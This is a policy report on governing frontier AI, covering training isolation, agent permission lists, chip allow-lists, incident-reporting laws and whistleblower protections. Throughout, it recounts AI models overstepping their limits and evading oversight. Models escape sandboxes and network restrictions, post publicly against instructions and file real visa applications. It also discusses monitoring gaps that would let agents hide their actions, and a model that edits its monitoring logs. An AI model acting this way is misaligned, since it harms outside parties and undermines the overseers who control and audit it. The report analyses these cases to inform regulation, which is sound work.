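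On 20 September a model again got around its network restrictions. Its training task was to find obscure information without internet access, but it exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. It asked a test question and then sent 18 requests for help with the task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The automatic shut-off did not trigger, and staff ended the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October.

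OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out the company's current rules. Frontier models train without live internet access. Sandboxes limit what each model may do, virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer) isolate its work from the underlying hardware, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models constantly red-team these defenses by trying to break out. A model must also pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

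Instead of the internet, the models browse an "offline world" of saved web pages. OpenAI has also built a central system called Control Room, which can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). If Control Room fails, it blocks all requests. Every research job that involves agents needs an approved safety case.

The isolation is still incomplete because some monitoring and testing need outside connections, as TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* explains. After July, OpenAI kept a few such services for metrics, logging and authentication, and its red-teaming agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some agents also escaped from virtual machines. OpenAI said in a statement,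 reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. The statement doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or to hide, and later models will probably be better at finding them.

Training a model in a copy of the web may also give it more reason to mistake the real internet for a copy. One of Anthropic's models has already made this mistake. It spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was on a full replica.

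OpenAI says that its models do not need the internet for training or for most testing, so isolation probably slows research little in the long run. Rebuilding slowed it more, and in August the company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring adds about 20% to the inference compute that it covers, so a job made up entirely of monitored inference that used to take 100 days would take about 120 on the same chips. Physically separating data centres from the internet would be a greater burden. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that companies would have to station research teams at data centres around the world, and doubted that the added security would justify it.

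Mandatory isolation would therefore do little to slow frontier AI. It would delay each developer once, while the developer rebuilt its systems, and only slightly after that. Its main benefit would be to protect outsiders from unfinished models. The White House Accord's terms on isolation are only voluntary, and the EU AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk but does not require offline training.

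### Limiting what deployed agents can do

An agent with no outside connections cannot book a train or pay an invoice, so rules for deployed agents have to restrict access without removing it. The simplest method is a permission list, which names what the agent may do and blocks everything else. The list for an agent that books travel might let it read a calendar, search four airlines' websites and hold a fare, but not open the owner's email.

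Software outside the model has to enforce the list, because an agent may not follow an instruction to stay within it. NDTV Profit's *AI Breaking Free?* reports that OpenAI told one of its internal agents to communicate only through Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the agent found a way to post publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Identity requirements would help the websites that agents visit. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it. If the operator also signs the identifier cryptographically, a website can check who is responsible for the agent, limit what it does, or refuse it entry. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. An ID scheme works well for operators who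 want to comply, but an attacker's agent will pose as a person. Websites could stop that only by making everyone prove that they are human, which would considerably reduce privacy.

Developers can also make an agent wait for human approval before it does anything consequential, such as spending money, deleting files or publishing. The time this takes depends on how many actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and each approval takes a minute. If 2% of the actions need approval, its owner needs ten minutes a day to review them. If all of them do, the owner needs more than eight hours, and the agent may save no time. People also stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of them. Many of those approvals were surely right, but a reviewer who approves nearly everything provides little protection.

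Existing law requires some of this in particular settings. The EU AI Act says that people must be able to oversee and stop high-risk systems. When a remote system identifies someone by their face or another physical trait, two people must usually confirm the match before anyone acts on it. These oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, though the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to postpone them, in some cases until December 2027. The Act also requires systems that talk to people to disclose that they are AI. In California, a qualified clinician rather than an algorithm must make any decision by a health insurer to refuse care as medically unnecessary. None of these laws requires agents to carry an ID that other computers can read, or requires a permission list.

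By August, other lawmakers in Congress were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill. A kill switch, like the Sanders–Casar power to take systems offline, applies after something has gone wrong, whereas a permission list applies beforehand.

Limits on customers' agents would do little to slow frontier research, except by reducing the revenue that pays for it. Limits on agents inside the labs could slow research much more. If a person had to approve every change an AI agent made to the code for training its successor, AI research could go no faster than people could review those changes.

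### Limiting which chips can connect

Restrictions on chips are meant to make large models harder to train. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once and constantly exchange results, so developers join them with very fast links. If the chips refuse to form those links outside a certain group, the size of the group limits the training run. The mechanism would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into each chip. A matching public key identifies the chip to others.
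2. A regulator, or the manufacturer on its behalf, signs a list of chips that may work together. This is a hardware allow-list.
3. The firmware, the low-level software that controls each chip, checks the signature and rejects any list that someone has altered.
4. Before two chips open a fast link, each sends the other a random number to sign with its secret key. A correct signature proves that the chip is the one on the list.
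5. If either chip fails the check, the link stays closed or runs very slowly.

In a fixed set, the list is permanent. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed fixed sets for exported chips in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024). A foreign buyer could use a modest group of chips for ordinary business but could not combine many groups into a supercomputer. An allow-list that the regulator can update lets the owner replace a broken chip, but a thief who stole the regulator's signing key could approve a cluster of any size.

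A fixed set of 64 of the chips from the earlier example would need more than 12 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while a set of 1,000 would need about 290 days. Limiting developers to small fixed sets would therefore slow training greatly if they could not train one model across many sets.

Whether the sets of chips could train a model together depends on the slow links between them. Each update to a model with a trillion parameters requires the sets to exchange about two terabytes. At one gigabyte per second, an exchange takes 33 minutes, and 100,000 of them take more than six years. But in *DiLoCo* (2023), Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of performance. With that reduction, the 100,000 exchanges would take less than five days. Their models had at most 400 million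 parameters, so the method may not work as well at a trillion. Still, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters across three continents in 2024.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to divide, because many copies of a model can attempt tasks separately and only occasionally share what they have learned. A fixed set also barely restricts inference on existing models, as long as each model fits within one set.

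The United States has tried a milder version. Its export controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined high performance with fast links, and Nvidia responded by making versions with slower links for China. In October 2023 the US government dropped the link-speed test and restricted chips by their performance instead. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 of the chips with slower links, so a moderate limit on link speed evidently does not stop skilled engineers. A fixed set would need far slower outside links, and the limit would have to cover ordinary network connections too, because data could otherwise pass through them.

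Some of the components needed for fixed sets already exist. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips contain identity keys and can prove which firmware they are running. But a fixed set would have to resist tampering by an owner with years of physical access to the chips. In 2025 an attack called TEE.fail defeated security features of Intel and AMD processors using physical access to the machine and less than $1,000 of equipment. Fixed sets probably still need years of engineering and testing. They would also cover only new chips, leaving the millions already in use unrestricted, and cloud companies could no longer regroup chips as customers' needs change.

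### How would an inspector check?

An inspector could check a sample of chips for tampering and try to link each one to a chip outside its set. This would work only if officials knew where the chips were. To test an agent, the inspector could pose as a customer, ask the agent to do something its permissions forbid, and see whether the software blocks the request.

Checking a training cluster is harder. The inspector would need a list of every connection out of it, including those for logging and software updates, and would then try to send a harmless message from inside the cluster to an outside server. A cluster that passed this test could fail it days later, because engineers change these systems all the time. The test also wouldn't show whether a very capable model could find a way out that the inspector had missed. To find out, the inspector would need models about as good at hacking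 as the one in the cluster, and often only the company under inspection has any.

A small trial shows what access an inspector might get. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports their estimate that only about 75–94% of internal traffic from agents using the more capable models was eligible for monitoring. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from what the evaluators published. It says it has fixed the flaws in its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this,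 so a government inspector would need the power to come back and check.

The inspector should also rely more on network records than on a model's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and they missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the targets as simulated.

In most of these incidents, the developer already had a rule against internet access. Anthropic wrote in its prompts that there was none, and OpenAI's September run was supposed to be offline. A law requiring companies to keep models under test off the internet would have required what they thought they were already doing. The models got out because of an open connection, a software flaw or a wrong setting. A more useful law would require developers to test the isolation before each run and keep testing it, to cut the connection automatically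 if a safeguard fails, and to hold outside testing companies to the same standard.

Penalties also need to be designed carefully. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, and then searched about 481 million transcripts for others. If every escape brought a large fine, even when the company disclosed it honestly, other companies would have a good reason to search less thoroughly.

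## What would developers have to report when something goes wrong?

Anthropic and OpenAI described their models' 2026 break-ins largely by choice and on their own timetable. A reporting law would make such disclosures mandatory. Its drafters have to decide who must report, what counts as a serious incident, how soon the report is due, which authority receives it, how much of it becomes public, and what the penalty is for failing to report. Defining a serious incident is the hardest part, because the events most worth knowing about early often harm no one.

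In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, though Congress has passed no law requiring it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces this demand to a disclosure by Anthropic. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. In February, the same White House had called a Utah AI bill "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). That bill, which died in the state senate, would among other things have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days.

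Three federal agencies followed with voluntary guidance that distinguishes cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its data is the target, from what the agencies call control incidents. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an outsider caused it, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agencies also want reports of near-misses, which stop short of a control incident but create a foreseeable risk of one.

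### What the rules require

The EU and California already have binding rules. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers signed and Meta refused to sign, specifies the Act's deadlines. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has a similar law, the only one of the three state laws to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

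Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report incidents. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the broader one. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), by Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, covers little besides reporting.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
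|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force for general-purpose models | In force | Takes effect January 2027 | Bill, introduced July 2026 | Bill, introduced June 2026 |
| Who reports | Providers of models with systemic risk (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Same threshold as California | Same threshold as California | Developers that the Commerce Department designates |
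| What counts | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; access to model parameters or loss of control that injures or kills someone; some deception of the developer | Close to California's list | California's list, but access to parameters and loss of control count without any injury | Evading oversight, theft of parameters, dangerous capabilities, some near-misses |
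| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | 7 days, or sooner for imminent harm |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commerce Department, plus state attorneys general who opt in | The Commerce Department, which tells congressional leaders within 48 hours about the gravest cases |
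| What the public sees | No duty to publish | Yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report by the new office | Yearly anonymised summary for Congress | No duty to publish |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation per day | $2 million per violation per day |

A penalty of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue for a company of any size. California's penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and even the smallest of those earns $1 million in less than a day. Under the federal bills, each day a company fails to report an incident is a new violation, so a company that hid one for 100 days could owe $100 million under one bill and $200 million under the other.

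Moran argues that his bill is needed because the government has had no formal way to learn when something goes wrong with an advanced model. In the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network praises the bill for fixing that "without dictating how companies innovate". That description is fair, but it also means the bill would not slow AI development.

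### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as one part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that its sponsors later split into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Rep. Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model moved her to support a bill. They introduced the FRONTIER Act in the week that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited the breach as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

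Duties would grow with the size of the company:

- Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 FLOP would report critical safety incidents and publish a report on each new model before or at release.
- A developer that also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past three years would publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, hire an outside auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department. Normally every three months, it would also send the department a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.
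- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over the same period would hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate and report to the government at least every six months.

The yearly audit checks only whether a company has followed its own plan, while the licensed assessor judges whether the plan is any good, which is much harder and more useful. The bill gives assessors immunity from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so a careless assessor mainly risks losing its licence.

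The Commerce Department could raise the compute and revenue thresholds but not lower them. That is an odd choice because algorithms keep improving. A model trained with just under 10^26 FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with just over that amount today, but its developer would not have to file any reports.

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised version, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text would have overridden state rules on incident reporting, whereas the revision would let more protective state laws stand. The full text had not appeared by the end of November. Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing that month and a floor vote in December, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action after the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. The bill will lapse when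 this Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

### A harmless break-in under each rule

Suppose a developer tests a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP by asking it to break into a mock company. The test environment's isolation fails, and the model enters a real company's servers, copies some files and stops. Nobody is hurt. The developer discovers the breach in its logs three weeks later.

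The developer would probably not have to report this in California. SB 53 covers loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and it covers catastrophic harm only if more than 50 people are killed or seriously injured or damage exceeds $1 billion. The clause on deception applies only if the model deceived its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that used an open connection hasn't done that. The developer would probably not have to report it under New York's amended law either, so that law's shorter deadline would make no difference.

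The EU's answer is less clear because its drafters wrote the definition of a serious incident for a different purpose. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to one of the listed harms, which suits a product in use, such as a CV screener that rejects women. But the Act uses the same term for the duties of model developers, whose worst problems may occur before any product exists. Copying a few files is not serious harm to property. If the files held personal data, the intrusion might breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and that breach would count as a listed harm.

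The code of practice partly fixes this. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, so a signatory would probably report. Meta, which hasn't signed the code, could argue that it needn't. The Act might not apply at all to a research prototype, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before they reach the market. One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face breach was such a prototype.

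Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would very likely have to report within 72 hours, because the bill lists "loss of control of such model" without requiring any harm. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* reads this as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. But the bill never defines loss of control, so a company's lawyers could argue that staff were able to switch the model off at any moment and that it was doing what the prompt asked. They would probably still advise filing, because the penalties are $1 million a day.

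The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that arises solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, provided the model is not in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate what it would do there. The developer could argue that the test was designed to elicit hacking. An official could reply that it wasn't designed to elicit an attack on a real company, and that a model that mistakes a real company for a test target during testing might do the same when working for a customer. The bill also requires developers to report a serious hacking capability on its own, so the Commerce Department would probably know about the model before the break-in, even if it never heard about the victim. Neither federal bill requires the developer to tell the company whose servers its model entered.

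All these deadlines run from the moment the developer learns what happened. In the example, nobody notices the incident for 21 days, so the fastest federal report arrives on day 24. Real cases have been slower. Hoefer describes an Anthropic model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. A 72-hour deadline would have saved a few days at most. To shorten the delay before detection, a law would have to require monitoring and specify how thorough it must be.

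### What reporting achieved elsewhere

The best-known success in incident reporting is in aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for warning those at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but it attracted few reports because the FAA could also suspend pilots' licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for most accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days.

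Pilots, air traffic controllers and others now file more than 100,000 reports a year. US airline travel has become far safer since 1976, but better engines, simulators and collision warnings also contributed, and there is no good way to isolate the effect of the reports.

Reporting has worked less well for medical devices. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals were reported to the US Food and Drug Administration, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report. Manufacturers must usually report within 30 days, but they still often miss the deadline. In *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (2025), Alexander Everhart and colleagues examined 4.4 million manufacturer reports from 2019 to 2022. About 71%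 arrived on time and 9% took more than six months.

Philips is an extreme example. It filed 30 reports between 2011 and April 2021 about crumbling foam in its breathing machines, then recalled millions of them. More than 100,000 reports followed in the next three years. Some of the later reports surely came from users who blamed the foam for unrelated illnesses, but it's hard to believe that there were only 30 problems to report in the first decade.

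Companies that suffer cyberattacks are also reluctant to say so. When the FBI secretly gained access to the systems of the Hive ransomware group in 2022, it found that only about 20% of the group's victims had reported the attack to law enforcement. Congress passed a law that year requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents within 72 hours, but the requirement depends on regulations that define those incidents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years later there was still no settled definition, and describes a similar problem with the phrase "critical safety incident".

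Reporting on frontier AI could work better than this in one respect, because only a handful of companies would have to report. An official could know the safety staff at each, which is impossible with hundreds of thousands of hospitals, utilities and clinics. But a plane crash or a failed pacemaker leaves evidence outside the company responsible, while an agent that disabled its own monitoring inside a lab may not.

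There are no official figures yet on how many incident reports AI developers have filed. California's first yearly summary is due in 2027. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 AI incidents for 2024, using a public database that relies mostly on press coverage. Few of those incidents would qualify under the laws above.

### From a report to a stop order

An incident report can slow a company only if someone has the power to act on it. Of the five texts, only the FRONTIER Act connects these reports to an order to stop developing a model. The sequence would go roughly as follows.

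The developer must file a report within 72 hours. The Commerce Department must review it and can order a new assessment if the company is in the largest class. An assessor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend development, release or internal use of the model, without advance notice in an emergency. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on new findings. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

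Even without a renewal, the two orders could therefore delay a model by 135 days, longer than the 100-day training run in the first section. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But a developer with an unrelated model in preparation could move its chips to that one, so its next frontier model might be delayed much less than the suspended one.

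The harmless break-in probably wouldn't lead to an order. The Secretary has to find a "present or impending" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. *Congress moves at tech pace* concludes that the government could see a lot but act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, asks for tools to make companies close gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The bill may allow slightly earlier action than that. The risk must be present or impending, but the bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material, so a bold Secretary might act while the harm was still some way off. A court would then decide whether the order was arbitrary.

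The same part of the bill would also make these orders the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court could refuse to enforce a measure like the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models if the government imposed it on that ground.

The other rules give governments less power to stop development. The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market, but the company could continue training its successor. California's and New York's laws let their agencies threaten fines but not halt a training run. Moran's bill has no stop order, so even perfect compliance would give the government much more information about frontier AI without delaying the next model.

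Officials may hesitate to act even when they have the power and the information. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. It issued a warning about the procedure for pilots and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

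### A channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, at the end of President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also started a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. China's State Council confirmed the channel the next day in nearly identical words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House document does not specify which agencies will run the channel or which incidents call for its use, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had mentioned uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

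The channel could be valuable if a model from an American lab got into a Chinese power company's network. Engineers there would have trouble telling the intrusion apart from an attack by the US government, and a quick call might prevent retaliation. But if the lab had 15 days to report, or no duty to report because nobody was hurt, American officials might know nothing about the intrusion when China called. The channel therefore needs a domestic rule that requires labs to report any intrusion abroad within hours, and none of the five texts has one.

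A channel between governments also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced an agreement to speed up work on military crisis communications. Neither arrangement limits what either country may build.

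### The cost of reporting and the temptation not to look

The paperwork would be cheap for companies of this size. A developer that filed 50 reports a year, each taking 200 hours of staff time at $200 an hour, would spend $2 million a year. The FRONTIER Act's middle class of developers spends at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so this is at most 0.6% of an average year's AI budget. For comparison, US officials estimated that the rule on cyber incidents they proposed in 2024 would cost industry $1.4 billion over 11 years, or roughly $4,400 for each of about 316,000 organisations.

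Finding the incidents costs more. OpenAI's monitoring already uses about a fifth as much compute as the inference it covers. The government would also need people to read the reports, and a broad definition of an incident could bring in more than they could handle. One Anthropic search covered 481 million transcripts. If one in 100,000 contained behaviour that arguably counted under Moran's bill, such as a clumsy attempt to get round a safeguard, that search alone would have produced about 4,800 reports.

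Companies worry more about what happens to a report after they file it. Patrick Hedger of the trade group NetChoice says in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the auditing and data-sharing rules in the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, could put trade secrets at risk. Hoefer points to legal exposure, since a plaintiff or prosecutor would want a candid account of what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. The FRONTIER Act limits access to incident reports inside the government but doesn't stop anyone from using them as evidence.

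This gives a company a reason to look less hard for incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to believe that an incident has occurred, so they never begin if the developer doesn't search its old logs. The objection is serious, and the experience with pilots in 1975 supports it, but it is more an argument for changing how the duty works than for having no duty. The law could require developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and search them on a schedule, as the October guidance already encourages in part, and could punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

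Moran's bill instead protects the report. Nobody could use it as evidence against the company in a civil, criminal or administrative case, although a victim could still sue using facts obtained independently. That is broader than the protection for pilots, which doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The bill also forbids any government to use the information "to regulate" the developer that supplied it, but doesn't limit the use of the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety. If officials learned from a report that a model was dangerous, and had some other legal power to halt it, they would have to persuade a judge that halting it was prevention rather than regulation.

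## Would protecting whistleblowers help enforce the rules?

A company that hides an incident, or avoids looking for one, still employs people who may know about it. Most of what a regulator needs to learn about frontier AI happens inside a few companies before release, and outsiders find out late: which tests a model failed, what managers decided to do about it, and what staff already use the model for. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. A tip from inside OpenAI might have reached the EU sooner, but probably only by a few days, because the company was slow to connect the breach to its own tests.

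Whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger at their own workplace, could do more to expose a deliberate breach. Suppose a company secretly trains a model above a compute cap and 100 employees know. If each has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If only 20 know, it is about 33%. Colleagues share managers, loyalties and a stake in the share price, so the true figures would be lower. The chance of a report would also fall as AI systems take over more of the work, since fewer people would need to know. Whistleblowers may therefore help least against fully automated AI research, which many supporters of slowing AI most want to control.

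### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general statute covers employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken a law, but not those who report a danger to the public that breaks no law. New York's statute covers both. Federal protections are spread across separate statutes written for particular problems, such as fraud against shareholders.

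Suppose a safety engineer in San Francisco discovers that a new model sometimes edits the logs that staff use to monitor it. Her managers let it write training code anyway. Nobody has been hurt, and no statute forbids the decision. If she tells the state attorney general and the company fires her for it, California's general whistleblower statute may not protect her. Many worrying decisions at AI companies are probably legal too, because few laws yet restrict what developers can do.

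SB 53 narrows the gap in two ways. It created legal duties, such as requiring a company to follow its own published safety framework, and any employee can safely report a breach to the authorities. If the company had promised in its framework to keep such models away from training code, the engineer would be reporting a violation of law. SB 53 also protects some employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

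### Three sets of protections

| | California SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Covers AI Act reports since 2 August 2026 | Bill in Congress since May 2025 |
| Who | Any employee, for breaches of law; only staff responsible for serious safety risks, for lawful dangers | Current and former staff, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
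| Which disclosures | Breaches of SB 53; a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal a leading model |
| To whom | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | The company, national authorities or the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers, colleagues with power to act |
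| Remedies | Damages, legal fees, a court order against retaliation | Set by national law; the employer must justify its treatment of the employee | The job back, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
| Silencing contracts | Developers may not make or enforce them against protected reports | No contract can waive the protection | No contract can waive the protection or force the dispute into arbitration |

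The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes retaliation fairly easy to prove. An employee has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. They must share the reports with their directors and officers every quarter, except with anyone a report accuses.

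The law's weakness is its scope. It protects staff "responsible" for safety risks, but LawAI points out that it is unclear exactly who they are. A court might include everyone in information security or only a small safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety testing. SB 53's high threshold for catastrophe also applies to reports of dangers that break no law, so a danger to exactly 50 people wouldn't qualify. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in under 11 minutes, so a lawsuit by the employee is the larger threat.

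The EU covers more kinds of people, and its AI Office runs a secure inbox where they can report anonymously and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). But AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, explains that protection from retaliation depends on having a contract under EU law. Like most people who build frontier models, the engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but the directive would not protect her job if her employer identified her.

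Her report would also have to concern a breach of the AI Act. That could include ignoring a serious risk, because the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce such risks. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the AI Office says within 14 working days whether it can handle a case, but it may take three months, or six in exceptional cases, to give feedback on what it has done. The office's unit that evaluates models has only 36 staff, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

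The federal bill would help the engineer most. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, she would not need to belong to a safety team or predict 50 deaths to be protected. She could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department did not decide within 180 days, sue the company in federal court.

But the bill protects reports of a danger only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue that this phrase, new to federal whistleblower law, would make employees prove both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. The engineer's company could add a second set of logs and say that it had responded. Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase and also cover people at outside organisations that test models. The bill protects these people against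 their own employer but not clearly against the developer.

Back pay may also fall short of what a whistleblower loses, because courts have not settled whether it includes shares that an employee has yet to earn. If the engineer receives $300,000 in salary and $1 million in shares each year, double back pay for a year out of work would be $600,000 without the shares, less than half of what she lost. Gitau and colleagues propose covering shares explicitly and adding fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

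Senator Chuck Grassley, the bill's sponsor, tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

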